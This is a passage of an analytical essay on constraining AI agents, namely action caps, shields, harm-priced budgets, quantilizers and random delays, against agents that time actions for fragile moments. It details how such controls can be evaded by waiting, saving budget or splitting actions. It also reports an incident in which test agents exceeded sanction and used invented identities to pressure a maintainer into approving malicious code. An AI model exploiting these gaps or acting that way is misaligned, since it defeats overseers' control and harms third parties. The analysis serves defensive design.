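To see how an action cap affects the best policy, suppose an action's cost is just its size, a, and its reward is its effect, L(s) × a. The agent can choose any a from 0 to 1 at each step, the limit d is an action budget, B, and the agent's actions don't affect which states come later.

The usual method is to replace the limit with a charge of λ for each unit of action, and to refund λB. The agent then maximises

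E[Σ (L(sₜ) − λ) aₜ] + λB.

Each step now contributes separately, so the agent should take the largest action allowed when leverage is above λ, where the bracket is positive, and do nothing when leverage is below λ. We then choose λ so that the agent uses exactly B on average. No other policy within the budget can do better, because the total effect of any such policy is at most the value of this expression, which the threshold rule maximizes.

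So λ is the shadow price, the extra effect the agent would get from one more unit of budget. A regulator who sets a budget is in effect imposing a deduction for each action, like the fixed one that Mguni and colleagues used.

In the earlier Pareto example with 10,000 moments, the share of moments above λ must equal B/10,000, so λ = (10,000/B)^(2/3).

| Budget per year | Shadow price λ | Average total effect, well timed | Effect per action | Total effect at random moments |
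|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 13,900 | 14 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 21.5 | 6,460 | 65 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 300 | 30 |
| 1 | 464 | 1,390 | 1,390 | 3 |

These totals are averages over many years, so they are higher than the totals for a typical year.

A tighter budget lowers the total effect, and a regulator who can't measure leverage may reasonably settle for that. But the effect falls only with the cube root of the budget. Halving the effect requires cutting the budget by seven-eighths. Reducing the effect by 90 per cent requires cutting the budget by 99.9 per cent, for example from 100 actions a year to one every ten years. If the agent's ordinary work is worth about the same each day, the regulator also loses 99.9 per cent of that work's value.

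A real learner may not find the best policy. Mguni and colleagues tested learning algorithms in a driving simulator where each use of the accelerator or brake carried a penalty. A standard algorithm finished with an average score of 0.24, and the same algorithm reached 2.63 when they gave it a separate decision about whether to act at all. A standard learner with a limited number of actions might therefore waste many of them, though adding this separate decision is one known fix.

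If actions do change later states, the agent should also count what an action adds to the leverage of later ones.

### Limits on expected cost and on the size of each action

A limit on expected cost still bounds the agent's average use when the agent chooses its timing, but it doesn't bound use in any particular year. In the Pareto example with a budget of 100, between about 80 and 120 moments would exceed the threshold in most years, and the agent would act at all of them.

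The variation is much worse if fragile moments cluster. Suppose they all fall in one crisis year out of every ten. An agent could take no actions for nine years and 1,000 in the tenth, and its average would still be 100 a year. Coursey and colleagues call this kind of constraint soft, because it holds on average but the agent may break it on a given occasion. That is a reasonable simplification for most purposes, but here the agent exceeds its average on the most dangerous occasions.

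Mguni and colleagues enforce a strict budget on an agent's actions by replacing the reward with a penalty once the agent exceeds it. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy always stays within the budget. Under a strict yearly budget, the agent can't save up nine years of actions and use them in the tenth, but it can still use a whole year's actions in one bad week.

Spreading the budget over time helps only if unused allowance expires. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns a total budget into a limit for each step. In the simplest version, the limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. With a budget of 100 and 10,000 steps, the agent may start by using 0.01 per step. If it uses nothing for the first 9,900 steps, the limit rises to 1 per step, and if it waits until the last step,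 it may use all 100. The tested version also lowers the limit when it predicts more risk, which would restrain an agent that had saved its budget, as long as the prediction was right.

A limit on the size of each action holds at every step, whenever the agent chooses to act. If no action may be larger than ε, an action taken in state s has an effect of at most ε × L(s), where L(s) is the maximum effect per unit of action size in that state. The limit therefore allows larger effects in states where L(s) is larger.

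### Shields

A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those too likely to lead to an unsafe state. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one shield protects an agent that has to cross a slippery grid without ending up in lava. The shield calculates the risk of every action in every position, then removes the unsafe ones from the agent's options at each step. It may allow a step to the left in the middle of the grid but block the same step at the edge.

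A shield's safety guarantee holds even when the agent chooses its moment, provided the shield's model is right. The agent gains nothing by waiting for a dangerous position, because the shield is strictest there. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent trained with such a shield will be safe. The proof assumes that the probabilities that determine safety are known, which the paper calls a strong assumption, though most shielding methods make it.

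The assumption matters more when the agent can distinguish states that the shield treats as the same. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in ordinary conditions and a 1 in 10 chance in fragile ones, which make up one moment in a thousand. A shield that doesn't distinguish the two conditions calculates an average risk of about 1 in 5,000, so it permits the action if its limit is 1 in 1,000. That average is correct for an agent that acts at random moments, but an agent that acts only in fragile conditions faces a risk about 500 times as high, and the shield still permits the action every time.

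A shield built on a wrong model may also be too strict. According to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing methods treat the model as fixed and correct, and a shield may block useful behaviour once the world departs from that model. Its operators would then have a reason to loosen it, as Citigroup loosened its limit on price moves in March 2020.

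Recent methods need less knowledge. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns, for each unknown probability, a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The method permits only policies that stay safe even under the worst values in those ranges. This requirement applies to policies that wait, so the guarantee also holds when the agent chooses its timing.

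If the model lists a fragile state that nobody has visited, the range for that state should be very wide. The shield would then use the worst case in that range and rightly restrict the agent heavily there. This protection doesn't cover fragile states missing from the list. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its estimates while the agent learns, but it assumes an unchanging environment with a known list of possible states and moves between them. That is realistic for a grid with lava, but nobody has such a list for a stock market. In the disaster example, more data would only narrow the range around the wrong average.

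### A bound that holds for every sequence

The safest approach is to ask what the agent could achieve with any sequence of actions the rules permit. Engineers call this a *reachability* question because it asks which states the system could reach. Those sequences include every choice of timing, so the answer accounts for an agent that waits.

For an action cap, the answer is the earlier bound, the total budget times the highest leverage the agent could ever encounter. If it may take k actions, none larger than ε, and the highest leverage is L_max, then

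total effect ≤ k × ε × L_max.

In the Pareto example, with 100 actions of size one and a highest leverage of 464, the bound is 46,400. That is nearly nine times what the agent achieves at the 100 best moments of a typical year, because only one moment has a leverage of 464.

The bound is useful only if somebody knows L_max, which is sometimes the case. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue up to 100 refunds a month, each of at most £20. Every pound refunded costs the shop one pound no matter when the agent issues it, so the cap limits the shop's refund losses to £2,000 a month.

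It works less well if actions make later actions more powerful. If each action raises the leverage of the next by 5 per cent, 100 actions together have about 26 times the effect they would have at constant leverage. L_max then has to cover every state that the agent could bring about, not just those that would occur without the agent.

Osogami's proposal to limit the number of consecutive actions also relies on a claim about all permitted sequences, but he calls each action harmless only "under normal states". If regulators gather evidence only in normal states, they can't use it to set L_max for a panic. He also warns that an advanced agent might behave well most of the time and act when its supervisors aren't paying attention. A limit on consecutive actions would stop such an agent only if it needed a long sequence of actions.

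### Estimating the highest leverage

Where leverage has no obvious ceiling, somebody has to estimate it from experience, and rare states are easy to miss. If a fragile state occurs in one moment in 1,000, the probability that it never appears in 500 independent observations is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

The tester has a 61 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual. It takes about 3,000 observations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the state at least once, and seeing it once isn't enough to measure leverage. Measuring it also requires someone to act in that state, which the tester may want to avoid.

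These figures are optimistic because fragile moments tend to cluster. If the same state still makes up one moment in 1,000 but occurs in runs of ten, a tester who watches 500 consecutive moments has about a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

If a tester sees no fragile moments in 500 observations, a standard statistical rule lets them conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such moments occur no more than about 0.6 per cent of the time. A year of 10,000 moments could still contain as many as 60 fragile ones, and an agent with 100 actions could use most of its actions in those moments.

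Using the highest leverage seen so far as L_max is also risky. In the Pareto example, the highest value in 500 moments is typically about 63, compared with 464 in a year and 2,150 in ten years. A bound based on 500 observations would be too low by a factor of about 7 after one year and 34 after ten. The Pareto distribution has no maximum, so no amount of data can establish one. Real systems must have some limit, such as the total value of a market, but a bound based on that would be too large to be much use.

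The agent also has to estimate leverage, but its problem is easier because it only needs to find some high-leverage moments and does well even if it misses the highest. A guarantee, however, fails if the estimate of the highest leverage is too low.

### Why leverage changes over time

All these calculations assume that the same action in the same state always has the same range of effects. This is true of lava, but people remember what happened last time, so the same action may affect them differently the second time.

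If an account posts a false headline that moves the market by 3 per cent, traders will probably trust its next headline less. If the first headline is true instead, they may react more strongly to the next. After the Citigroup crash, the firm cut its order limits, and in March 2020 the Federal Reserve lent heavily to calm the markets. Reactions can also increase a small action's effect, since traders withdraw their orders when they expect trouble and banks hold back payments when others do. In principle, a model could restore fixed probabilities by including everyone's beliefs in the state, but nobody can observe them.

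These changes also make the agent's task harder, because if it learned about leverage from the last panic, it may misjudge the next one. They are a bigger problem for a guarantee, because people rely on the guarantee all the time, while an agent that is unsure can wait.

Most constraint methods aren't built for an agent that picks its moment. According to *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), work on constrained Markov decision processes typically assumes that the environment stays the same or changes slowly. The paper adds that safety filters mostly react once the agent proposes an unsafe action, and don't anticipate when a change will make it hard to adapt safely.

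Coursey and colleagues tested what happens when the environment changes abruptly. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach past a coffee mug without tipping it. The task changed every two million steps, but the rule about the mug stayed the same. An established safe-learning method began tipping the mug much more often when the task switched from closing a tap to pressing a button, and again when the button task returned. One of the researchers' own methods avoided these spikes, but it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for the established method.

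The researchers made the test easier by assuming that the agent knows when the task has changed, whereas markets have no such signal. The violations came mainly from agents that hadn't yet adapted. No agent in the study could choose to act just after a change, but the results suggest that learned constraints are weakest then, which is when an agent looking for fragile moments might want to act.

Tomashevskiy's driving experiment shows how much fixed limits achieve and what they miss. A simulated car had to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and the quality of the car's sensors changed.

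| Method | Average safety violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Constraints adapted to current and predicted conditions | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97 per cent of the violations, so they are useful. Adapting the constraints removed about two-thirds of the rest and reduced the reward by another 8 per cent. But the program that detected the conditions read them directly from the simulator, which is impossible on a real road. The researchers also set the schedule on which conditions changed, and the car had no reason to seek out the bad ones.

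Tomashevskiy says his guarantees hold only if detection and prediction are accurate, the constraints correctly express what is safe, the budget is divided in a valid way, a safe action is always available, and changes are small enough for predictions to remain informative. A sudden panic could violate several of these conditions at once. The April 2025 tariff headline moved the whole market within minutes, and no one could have predicted its wording from the preceding week's prices.

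*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers hidden changes from how the environment behaves and is stricter when its predictions are less certain. The shield reduced violations in simulations, including under conditions unlike those in training. The paper's bound on the average cost depends on the size of the prediction errors. If designers measure those errors in ordinary states, the bound they calculate may be much too low for an agent that acts mainly where predictions are poor.

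### The low-stakes assumption

Even if nobody can guarantee an agent's safety in advance, developers might still correct it as they go along. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains in his post *low stakes alignment* when this is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

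In such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while when conditions change. The developers retrain it on the new data, its behaviour improves, and the total damage in the meantime is small. They don't have to anticipate every tricky case, because they can retrain the system after one occurs.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make, supposing that the system behaves as intended from then on. Let m be the delay, in decisions, before the developers can retrain on what has just happened. The aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant times

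ρ × m × √T.

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks over time. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only if ρ × m, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Fragile moments make ρ large. In the Pareto example, with a delay of ten decisions and a constant of one, the bound for a year of 10,000 decisions would be 3,000 if every decision had the average leverage of 3. That is a tenth of the combined effect of acting at every moment. With the year's highest leverage of 464, the bound is 464,000, which is more than 15 times that combined effect, so it guarantees nothing.

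Waiting longer doesn't help in this example, because the highest leverage also grows with the number of decisions, in proportion to T^(2/3). As a result, the bound on the loss per decision rises by nearly half between the first year and the tenth. The bound shrinks only if the Pareto exponent is above 2, meaning that extreme moments are considerably rarer than in the example. With heavier tails, this argument no longer shows that retraining would work, though it doesn't prove that retraining would fail.

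Retraining also requires examples of bad behavior. An agent that saves its harmful actions for a fragile moment produces no such examples beforehand, so the developers first see the problem after the damage is done.

None of this refutes Christiano, because he doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. He splits the problem of making AI safe roughly into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes, which includes the case of an agent choosing fragile moments. He proposes to work on the low-stakes part because it is easier to define.

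An action cap works when the low-stakes assumption holds. If no small number of decisions matters much, L_max is small, so a cap on the number of actions limits the harm. Christiano worries that even then, things could go badly wrong through thousands of tiny changes that people don't understand. A cap is a good defence against this because it stops the agent from making that many changes.

### What present agents have done

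The earlier experiments on game-playing programs showed that a few well-timed perturbations can defeat a trained policy. Tests in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, also provided some evidence of capable agents choosing where to act in the real world.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. The agents had access to the internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

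In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on human vigilance.

This is an example of targeting. A maintainer's decision can have a far greater effect than most because a single approval can put code onto the computers of everyone who uses a project. The agent wasn't told to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that it kept looking for a way to complete a very hard task, and a faulty prompt sometimes made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately.

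AISI advises caution in interpreting this because there were few such events, the conditions were unusual, and it isn't clear when the agent understood that its actions were real. A tight cap would probably have hindered this agent, which relied on repeated messages and several accounts. But one agent also left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so a separate cap on each agent would not have limited their combined actions.

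The incident isn't evidence that agents time their actions. AISI describes persistence over several days but doesn't report that any agent waited until its target was more vulnerable. It also doesn't mention a tight limit on actions, and without one an agent has little reason to save them.

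## Constraints that take the moment into account

US position limits shrink as a futures contract nears delivery, because traders' leverage rises then and the date is known in advance. Most fragile moments can't be scheduled this way, so anyone designing a similar rule for AI agents would have to estimate leverage as conditions change or weaken the agent's control over when it acts.

### Caps that shrink as leverage rises

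If b is the effect that a regulator will accept from a single action, the cap is

allowed size = b / L(s).

Effect is leverage times size, so an action of the allowed size has the same effect, b, whenever the agent takes it. In the earlier order-book example, selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by one cent in a busy market and by fifty cents in a nearly empty one. If b is one cent, the agent may sell 1,000 shares in the busy market but only 20 in the nearly empty one.

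The regulator has to estimate leverage. If its estimate for the nearly empty market is ten times too low, the rule permits 200 shares and the price falls by ten cents. That is ten times the fall the regulator intended, but still far better than the fifty cents that a fixed cap of 1,000 shares would permit.

The Pareto example shows which errors matter most. Suppose the agent has 100 actions a year, each no larger than one, and b is 3, the average leverage.

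| Rule | Total effect of 100 well-timed actions |
|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 5,340 |
| Adjusted cap, accurate estimates | 300 |
| Adjusted cap, estimates ten times too low at the ten most fragile moments | 570 |
| Adjusted cap, ten most fragile moments mistaken for ordinary ones | 2,180 |
| Adjusted cap, estimates ten times too low at every moment | 2,810 |

With accurate estimates, an agent acting at random moments would have a total effect of about 185, so the gain from timing falls from 18 to about 1.6. A tenfold error at a few moments does limited damage. But failing to notice ten fragile moments in a year of 10,000 restores about two-fifths of the effect that the fixed cap allowed.

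Under an adjusted cap, the agent does best to act when the regulator's estimate of leverage is furthest below the true value, so timing helps it only if it knows something the regulator doesn't. In the earlier bell-curve model, an agent with perfect knowledge that acts at one moment in 100 has a gain of 20 under a fixed cap. The gain falls to about 10 if the cap follows an estimate that captures half the variation in log leverage, and to about 3 if the estimate captures nine-tenths.

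The rule is promising for trades, because a regulator can read an order book as well as an agent can. It works less well for a vote or a post, because the agent can't shrink either to a fiftieth of its size. For these actions, the rule is in effect a ban whenever leverage exceeds b.

The agent could also split a large sale into many orders of 20 shares. To prevent that, the rule has to deduct each order's estimated effect from a shared total.

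### Budgets that charge for expected harm

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a budget of this kind, based on insurance. Before an AI agent acts, a program estimates how much risk the action adds and deducts a *toll* from the budget. If the budget can't cover the toll, the program blocks the action, replaces it with a safer one or asks a person.

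Chen charges only for *side-effect-bearing actions*. These change the likely state of something external that the contract names, such as a financial ledger, a database or a message to a third party. The agent must also be unable to undo the change by itself, freely and at once, within the contract's limits on time and cost. Payments, emails and trades count, but internal reasoning doesn't.

Each action has a *safe default*, the least committing action that serves the same intention. For sending an email it might be saving a draft, and for a trade, a simulated trade. The contract fixes these defaults in advance so that the operator can't pick whichever one makes the toll look small. The toll is

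c = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default),

where ρ turns a range of possible losses into a single figure. Both terms assume that the agent follows the same policy afterwards, and a negative toll counts as zero. Chen's main choice for ρ is

ρ(L) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γL)],

in which L is the loss (not leverage) and a higher γ gives more weight to large losses.

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £100,000 on a calm day and a 1 in 10 chance in a panic, and that the safe default carries no risk. With γ at 0.05 per thousand pounds, the toll per action is about £2,750 on a calm day and £55,100 in a panic. A budget of £60,000 therefore allows 21 actions on calm days or one in a panic.

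The calculation depends on the program recognising a panic. If panics make up 1 per cent of the time and the program can't distinguish them from calm days, it charges about £5,140 for each action. An agent that can distinguish them could then take 11 actions, all during panics, with an expected loss of £110,000.

Exact tolls take too long to calculate, so the program deducts an upper estimate of each one from the budget. Chen's main theorem is that if there is at least a 95 per cent chance that none of these estimates is too low, there is at least the same chance that the true tolls of all the actions taken add up to no more than the starting budget. This limits the risk the agent takes on but not the losses that follow. The one action that the budget allows in a panic still has a 1 in 10 chance of losing £100,000.

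Another theorem is that an agent can't reduce its total toll by splitting an action into smaller ones. The toll is the increase in a function Φ of the agent's total exposure. Suppose Φ is the total refunds in pounds, squared and then divided by 1,000. An agent with no earlier refunds pays a toll of £10 for a £100 refund. If it makes five £20 refunds instead, the tolls are £0.40, £1.20, £2.00, £2.80 and £3.60, which also add up to £10.

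The proof works because Φ depends only on exposure, so the toll is the same in a panic as on a calm day. Chen uses a separate variable to let the risk of loss depend on outside conditions as well. But if Φ changed with those conditions, the tolls for the pieces would no longer add up to the toll for the whole, and an agent could reduce its total toll by building up its exposure while tolls were low.

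Chen also shows that the tolls are consistent over time, meaning that if one prospect is sure to look at least as risky as another tomorrow, it can't look less risky than the other today. He also gives conditions under which the toll on an irreversible action must be positive.

The theorems assume that someone can model what would happen with and without the action, and that each action is recorded before the program sets the toll for the next. The budget theorem also assumes that the upper estimates hold for the actions the agent chooses. A common way to set these estimates is to measure the errors on past cases and add a margin, which works if future cases resemble past ones. Chen notes that an agent whose choices depend on the tolls generally breaks this assumption. He doesn't prove a general result for an adversary, so the case of an agent that looks for moments when the toll is too low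 remains open.

A related paper on training, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats harm separately from the outcome the agent pursues and limits how far a learned policy's expected harm can exceed that of the best policy. This is also a limit on an average, so it allows rare, large harms.

### How a harm-priced budget works in practice

Chen's companion paper *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a working version, a program that quotes a price for an action, reserves that amount and issues a permit. The permit lapses if relevant conditions have changed since the quote, so an agent can't get a low quote when conditions are calm and use it later in a panic. This protection covers only the conditions that the program checks.

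The working version still contains an ordinary cap. Refunds and store credits below a fixed amount never incur a toll, although the program is supposed to recognise a large refund that an agent has split into smaller ones. If there are moments when a small payment does great harm, the agent can wait for such a moment and make the payment without incurring a toll.

This version also aims to cover actual losses, so it holds larger reserves. Suppose the operator accepts a 5 per cent chance that losses will exceed reserves at some point in 100 actions, and divides that risk equally. Each reserve can then have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too small. In the invented example, the £100,000 loss is more likely than that even on a calm day, so every action needs a £100,000 reserve and the £60,000 budget allows no actions. Chen accepts that the program will refuse more actions than actual losses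 would justify, because the guarantee requires it.

Chen tested the program on database changes, refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserves needed to release half of the agents' authority differed by a factor of 22 between settings. In a live test with three language models and a real database, the program prevented all losses at a low budget. These tests measured how much the program lets through at a given budget, but didn't show whether its prices would rise in time for a panic.

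### Judging whole sequences

Osogami's limit on consecutive actions avoids estimating harm at each moment. It is the simplest case of the broader idea that a sequence of actions is acceptable if it is similar enough to reference sequences that have proved very safe. The developer would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take before a person steps in, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

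Evidence that longer sequences of actions are safe is hard to gather. An agent with ten possible actions has a billion possible sequences of nine, so nobody could test them all before allowing sequences of ten, let alone test them from every starting state. Any realistic evidence comes from a sample, probably taken mostly under ordinary conditions. Even if nine actions were safe, a tenth may not be, because the first nine may have brought the system to a tipping point.

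Whether timing counts depends on how the regulator measures similarity. One measure that Osogami mentions, *dynamic time warping*, matches sequences that unfold at different speeds, which is useful for recognising the same word spoken slowly or quickly. A regulator using it would treat ten posts spread over a year as much the same as ten posts in the middle of a panic.

Counting each step of waiting as an action would limit how long an agent could watch for an opportunity. If one moment in 1,000 is fragile, an agent that must consult a person after 20 steps has about a 2 per cent chance of meeting a fragile moment before then. But if the person routinely lets it continue, the agent gets 500 of these 20-step periods in a year of 10,000 moments, and it can wait through nearly all of them and act only in the few that contain a fragile moment.

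A regulator could instead accept each reference sequence only under the conditions in which people had tested it, and require approval in any others. An agent could then post without approval in a calm market but would need it on the day of a tariff announcement. This loses part of the proposal's appeal to Osogami, because somebody has to observe the conditions, but recognising unfamiliar conditions is easier than estimating leverage.

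Osogami also wants to count the combined actions of cooperating agents, for example when one passes its results to another. He has no solution for agents that help one another by chance.

### Quantilizers

Another approach is to make the agent search less hard for the best moment. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, proposed the *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would take and how often they would take them. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction, q. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists quantilizers among methods that limit how hard an AI system optimises. The hope is that exploiting a flaw in the goal takes a harder search than doing what people wanted.

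According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that chooses from the best fraction q of actions causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of relying on the trusted distribution. Choosing from the best 1 per cent makes an action at most 100 times as likely as before, so expected harm rises by at most a factor of 100, even if all the harmful actions are in that 1 per cent. If people's plans cause an average of £10 of hidden harm, the quantilizer's plans cause at most £1,000 on average.

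The factor of 100 applies to a single choice and can grow quickly when an agent makes several. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, each of which people take 1 per cent of the time, independently. People take all three once in a million attempts. If each step ranks in the best 1 per cent, an agent that quantilizes separately at every step takes all three every time, which raises expected harm by a factor of a million. If it chooses a three-step plan at once, the factor is still at most 100. To keep the overall factor at 100 while choosing step by step, it would have to sample from the best 22 per cent each time.

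The same difference affects timing. Suppose that people act at random in 1 per cent of the 10,000 moments in the Pareto example, and that a quantilizer with q at 0.01 decides at each moment whether to act or wait. Acting makes up exactly 1 per cent of the distribution, so the quantilizer always takes whichever option ranks higher. When a limited budget makes it worth saving actions for the 100 most fragile moments, it acts in exactly those moments, as an agent with a threshold rule would. Its gain from timing is therefore 18, well within the permitted factor of 100.

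Quantilizing over plans for the whole year works much better. A person who acts at 100 random moments has a 1 per cent chance of including the most fragile one, so the best 1 per cent of plans are mostly ones that include it. Such a plan has a total effect of about 750 in a typical year, only two and a half times the average. Hardly any of the trusted plans put all 100 actions at the most fragile moments, and the quantilizer can make such plans only 100 times as common. But an agent with a plan for the year can't respond to events unless the plan includes a response to them.

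The guarantee also depends on what the trusted distribution contains. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results, as routine sales may in a panic. If a panic makes people's usual actions 50 times as harmful, the limit on the quantilizer's harm also rises 50-fold.

The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains when other methods are better. A quantilizer's guarantee assumes that any effects the goal leaves out can only make an action worse. If these hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, people's actions may look harmless on average only because great benefits offset great harms. A quantilizer might select the harmful ones, so only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited anyway, simply choosing the best action may be better. Imitation is also better if no fairly common action does much better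 than the average one.

### Advance commitment and random delay

A regulator who can't recognise fragile moments can still make it harder for an agent to act in them. The agent could commit to a schedule in advance, or a separate program could carry out each action after a random delay.

Suppose timing gives an agent an 18-fold gain, and the extra leverage of a fragile moment halves every ten minutes. A random delay of up to an hour reduces the average gain to about 5. If the extra leverage halves only every two weeks, the same delay has almost no effect on the gain. Reducing it to about 5 would then take random delays of up to 12 weeks, close to the 90 days that American executives usually wait before selling under a new trading plan. The regulator therefore has to know roughly how long fragile moments last, but not when they occur.

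The delay should be random because an agent can plan around a fixed one. If the market is always thin for the ten minutes before it opens fully, an agent facing a fixed one-hour delay can submit its order an hour earlier. With a random delay of up to an hour, no more than one order in six can be expected to land in those ten minutes, and the rest still use up the agent's budget.

The agent must not be able to cancel an action that is waiting to run, or it could submit many actions and keep only the well-timed ones. Executives exploited a similar option to cancel trades in their trading plans. Such cancellations are easier to prevent in software, because the operator can give a separate program control of the queue. That program could still stop an action if conditions had become dangerous, provided the agent couldn't influence its decision.

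Committing to a date is not enough if the agent can choose the content later, as it could with a daily post. Fixing the wording in advance would prevent this but would also make most posts about current events useless.

Another way to discourage waiting is to train an agent to care only about the near future, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes as limiting its planning horizon. The horizon may have to be extremely short. In the earlier example, where the stakes are 1 in 99 per cent of periods and 100 in the rest, acting in an ordinary period gains 1, while acting in the next period gains 1.99 on average. An agent that looks just one period ahead will therefore keep waiting until the stakes reach 100. To remove this incentive, training would have to stop the agent from considering even the next period, which would make it useless for most long tasks.

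### The cost of inaction in a crisis

All these rules can also stop an agent from helping when help matters most. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve's lending did so much good because financial markets were under severe stress. During the false tariff story of April 2025, an accurate correction at 10:14 would have helped far more than one an hour later. A rule that silenced AI agents whenever prices moved quickly would have kept them from posting the correction.

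In the Pareto example, banning actions of size one whenever leverage exceeds 3 affects only 19 per cent of moments, but those moments account for 58 per cent of all leverage. An agent that did good work at random moments would lose more than half of its benefit under the ban.

If good and bad effects grow equally with leverage, a fragile moment is not by itself a reason to restrict an agent whose actions normally do more good than harm. The case for restriction depends on other ways these moments differ from ordinary ones. An agent with a harmful goal would seek them out, a well-meaning agent may be less reliable in conditions it has never encountered, and some losses in a crisis are permanent while many benefits are temporary.

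Suppose that 99 agents in 100 would help in a crisis and one would do harm. Silencing them all is worthwhile only if the harmful agent would do more than 99 times as much harm as each helpful one would do good. That is plausible if the agents can delete a bank's records, because no single helpful act there would do nearly as much good as the deletion would do harm. It is less plausible if they can only post short messages, which others can correct.

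In principle, a toll based on expected harm handles this problem best. The toll measures the extra risk compared with the safe default, so a payment incurs no toll if delaying it would be more dangerous than making it. In practice, the program might not detect that delay is more dangerous in a crisis unlike any in its data, and a cautious upper estimate of the risk would then block a helpful payment. Chen also warns that tolls may lead an agent to refuse to act at all when it has no safer alternative.

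The toll also depends on whose losses the contract counts. An agent that sells a falling share may reduce its own firm's risk while worsening a market panic. If the contract counts only the firm's losses, the sale may carry no toll.

The usual solution in such cases is to ask a person, but in a financial crisis the people with the authority to decide may not have time to respond. Operators could approve a few narrow actions in advance, such as correcting the agent's own false statement or cancelling an order that hasn't yet traded. They could also let the agent act only in response to requests for help, so that someone else chooses the moment, though a harmful agent could still misuse a request.

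### Simple caps or limits on outcomes

Some would conclude that only limits on outcomes are enough. An action cap doesn't forbid causing a market crash or a bank run, so an agent that can cause one with permitted actions breaks no rule. Any refinement of the cap that ignores outcomes has the same weakness, and a more capable agent will be better at finding it. If there is no known limit to how much effect a small action can have, no cap above zero guarantees that an agent can't cause a crash.

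Osogami accepts that judging actions by the state in which an agent takes them is sound in theory, but doubts that anyone can do it in practice. Researchers have proposed measuring an agent's impact by, for example, whether other states of the world remain reachable or other goals remain achievable after it acts. Osogami points out that these measures have worked only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds.

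Checking an outcome also takes time. A rule that stops an agent once prices have fallen by 5 per cent takes effect after much of the damage is done, and someone still has to establish that the agent caused the fall. Forecasting the harm avoids the delay, but the model may be wrong in exactly the conditions where the limit matters.

A simple cap doesn't depend on that model. An auditor can count refunds or posts without knowing whether a panic was under way, and the cap limits the harm from both careless agents and agents that act too often. A tighter cap also reduces the effect of an agent that times its actions well, but by less than it appears to, as the Pareto example showed.

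Operators can use a fixed cap and an adjusted cap together. When the adjusted cap wrongly treated the ten most fragile moments as ordinary, the fixed limit of one on the size of each action kept the total effect to 2,180. Without that limit, the rule would have allowed actions of size three wherever leverage was estimated at 1, and the same mistake could have up to tripled the effect at those ten moments. A fixed cap is most useful as a backstop, because it still holds when the estimate of leverage is wrong.
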